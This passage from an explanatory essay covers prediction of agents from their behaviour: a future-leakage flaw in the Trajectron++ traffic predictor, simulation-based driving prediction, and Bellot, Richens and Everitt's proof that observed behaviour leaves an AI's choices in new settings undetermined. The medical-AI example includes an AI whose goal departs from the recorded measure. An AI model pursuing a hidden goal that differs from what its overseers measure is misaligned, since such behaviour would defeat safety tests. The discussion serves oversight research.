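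They then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a leading prediction network at the time, using recordings of real traffic. They divided the robot car's next six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each improved the forecast of what other road users would do in the first two seconds. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, because nobody can react to a move that hasn't happened yet, but each contributed about a third as much as the first. Their contributions dropped to almost zero when the researchers blocked the input that let the network use the whole path at once.

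Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't catch this error, because knowing the future does improve predictions of recorded traffic. On one of three measures, knowing the robot's path improved the original network's forecasts by 13.4% but the corrected network's by only 4.8%. On the other two, the networks hardly differed. Tang and colleagues didn't show that the error causes accidents, and they expect it to matter only in the small share of traffic where drivers react closely to each other.

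A simulation that moves all the cars forward one step at a time avoids this error, because each simulated driver can respond only to what has already happened. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) runs learned driver models this way for ten seconds. In one demonstration, a car drives farther than in the original forecast, which allows another to move off earlier. The simulated drivers can still react differently from real people to manoeuvres that no recorded driver tried.

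### How much can behaviour reveal?

All of these tests use an agent's behaviour in one setting to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this is possible for an agent that always picks the action it expects to turn out best. The paper assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal, and that the agent correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer watched it.

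Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of them, and treatment B for half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everybody good blood pressure. Treatment A seems the better choice for these patients, but the AI might choose B.

The records show how the treatments work only for the 40% who had good blood pressure anyway. They contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to A's advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the second drug has improved their blood pressure. If B would cure all of them and A none, they contribute −0.6, and if the reverse is true they contribute 0.6. So

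−0.4 ≤ (success rate of A) − (success rate of B) ≤ 0.8

An AI that expected a result near the lower limit would choose B, and one that expected a result near the upper limit would choose A. The two AIs would have behaved identically in the old setting. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds for this kind of change are exact, so no other analysis of the same behaviour could narrow them.

The prediction becomes possible when the old setting resembles the new one closely enough. If a share p of the recorded patients had good blood pressure and the treatments worked for them as before, an observer could rule out B when

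0.5 × p > 1 − p

which means that p must be above two thirds. Watching the AI in more than one setting also helps. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients will change, and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no choice can be ruled out.

The AI may also be pursuing something slightly different from what the records measure. Suppose the AI's own goal is met in at least 90% of the cases recorded as successes. The paper's lower limit on A's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's goal relates to the recorded measure, the limit is −1, and the observer learns nothing from the behaviour about what the AI will do next.

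A conditioned predictor chooses actions partly by how common they were in its data, so it isn't the kind of agent these theorems describe. This reliance on common actions makes it easier to predict in familiar situations, as the shutdown game shows, but in an unfamiliar one the observer also has to guess whose behaviour the model will draw on.

The same arithmetic limits what a safety test with simulated users can establish. If a chatbot passes every test but 2% of its real users are unlike anybody in the tests, its failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. Testing with more simulated users of the same kind won't narrow that range.
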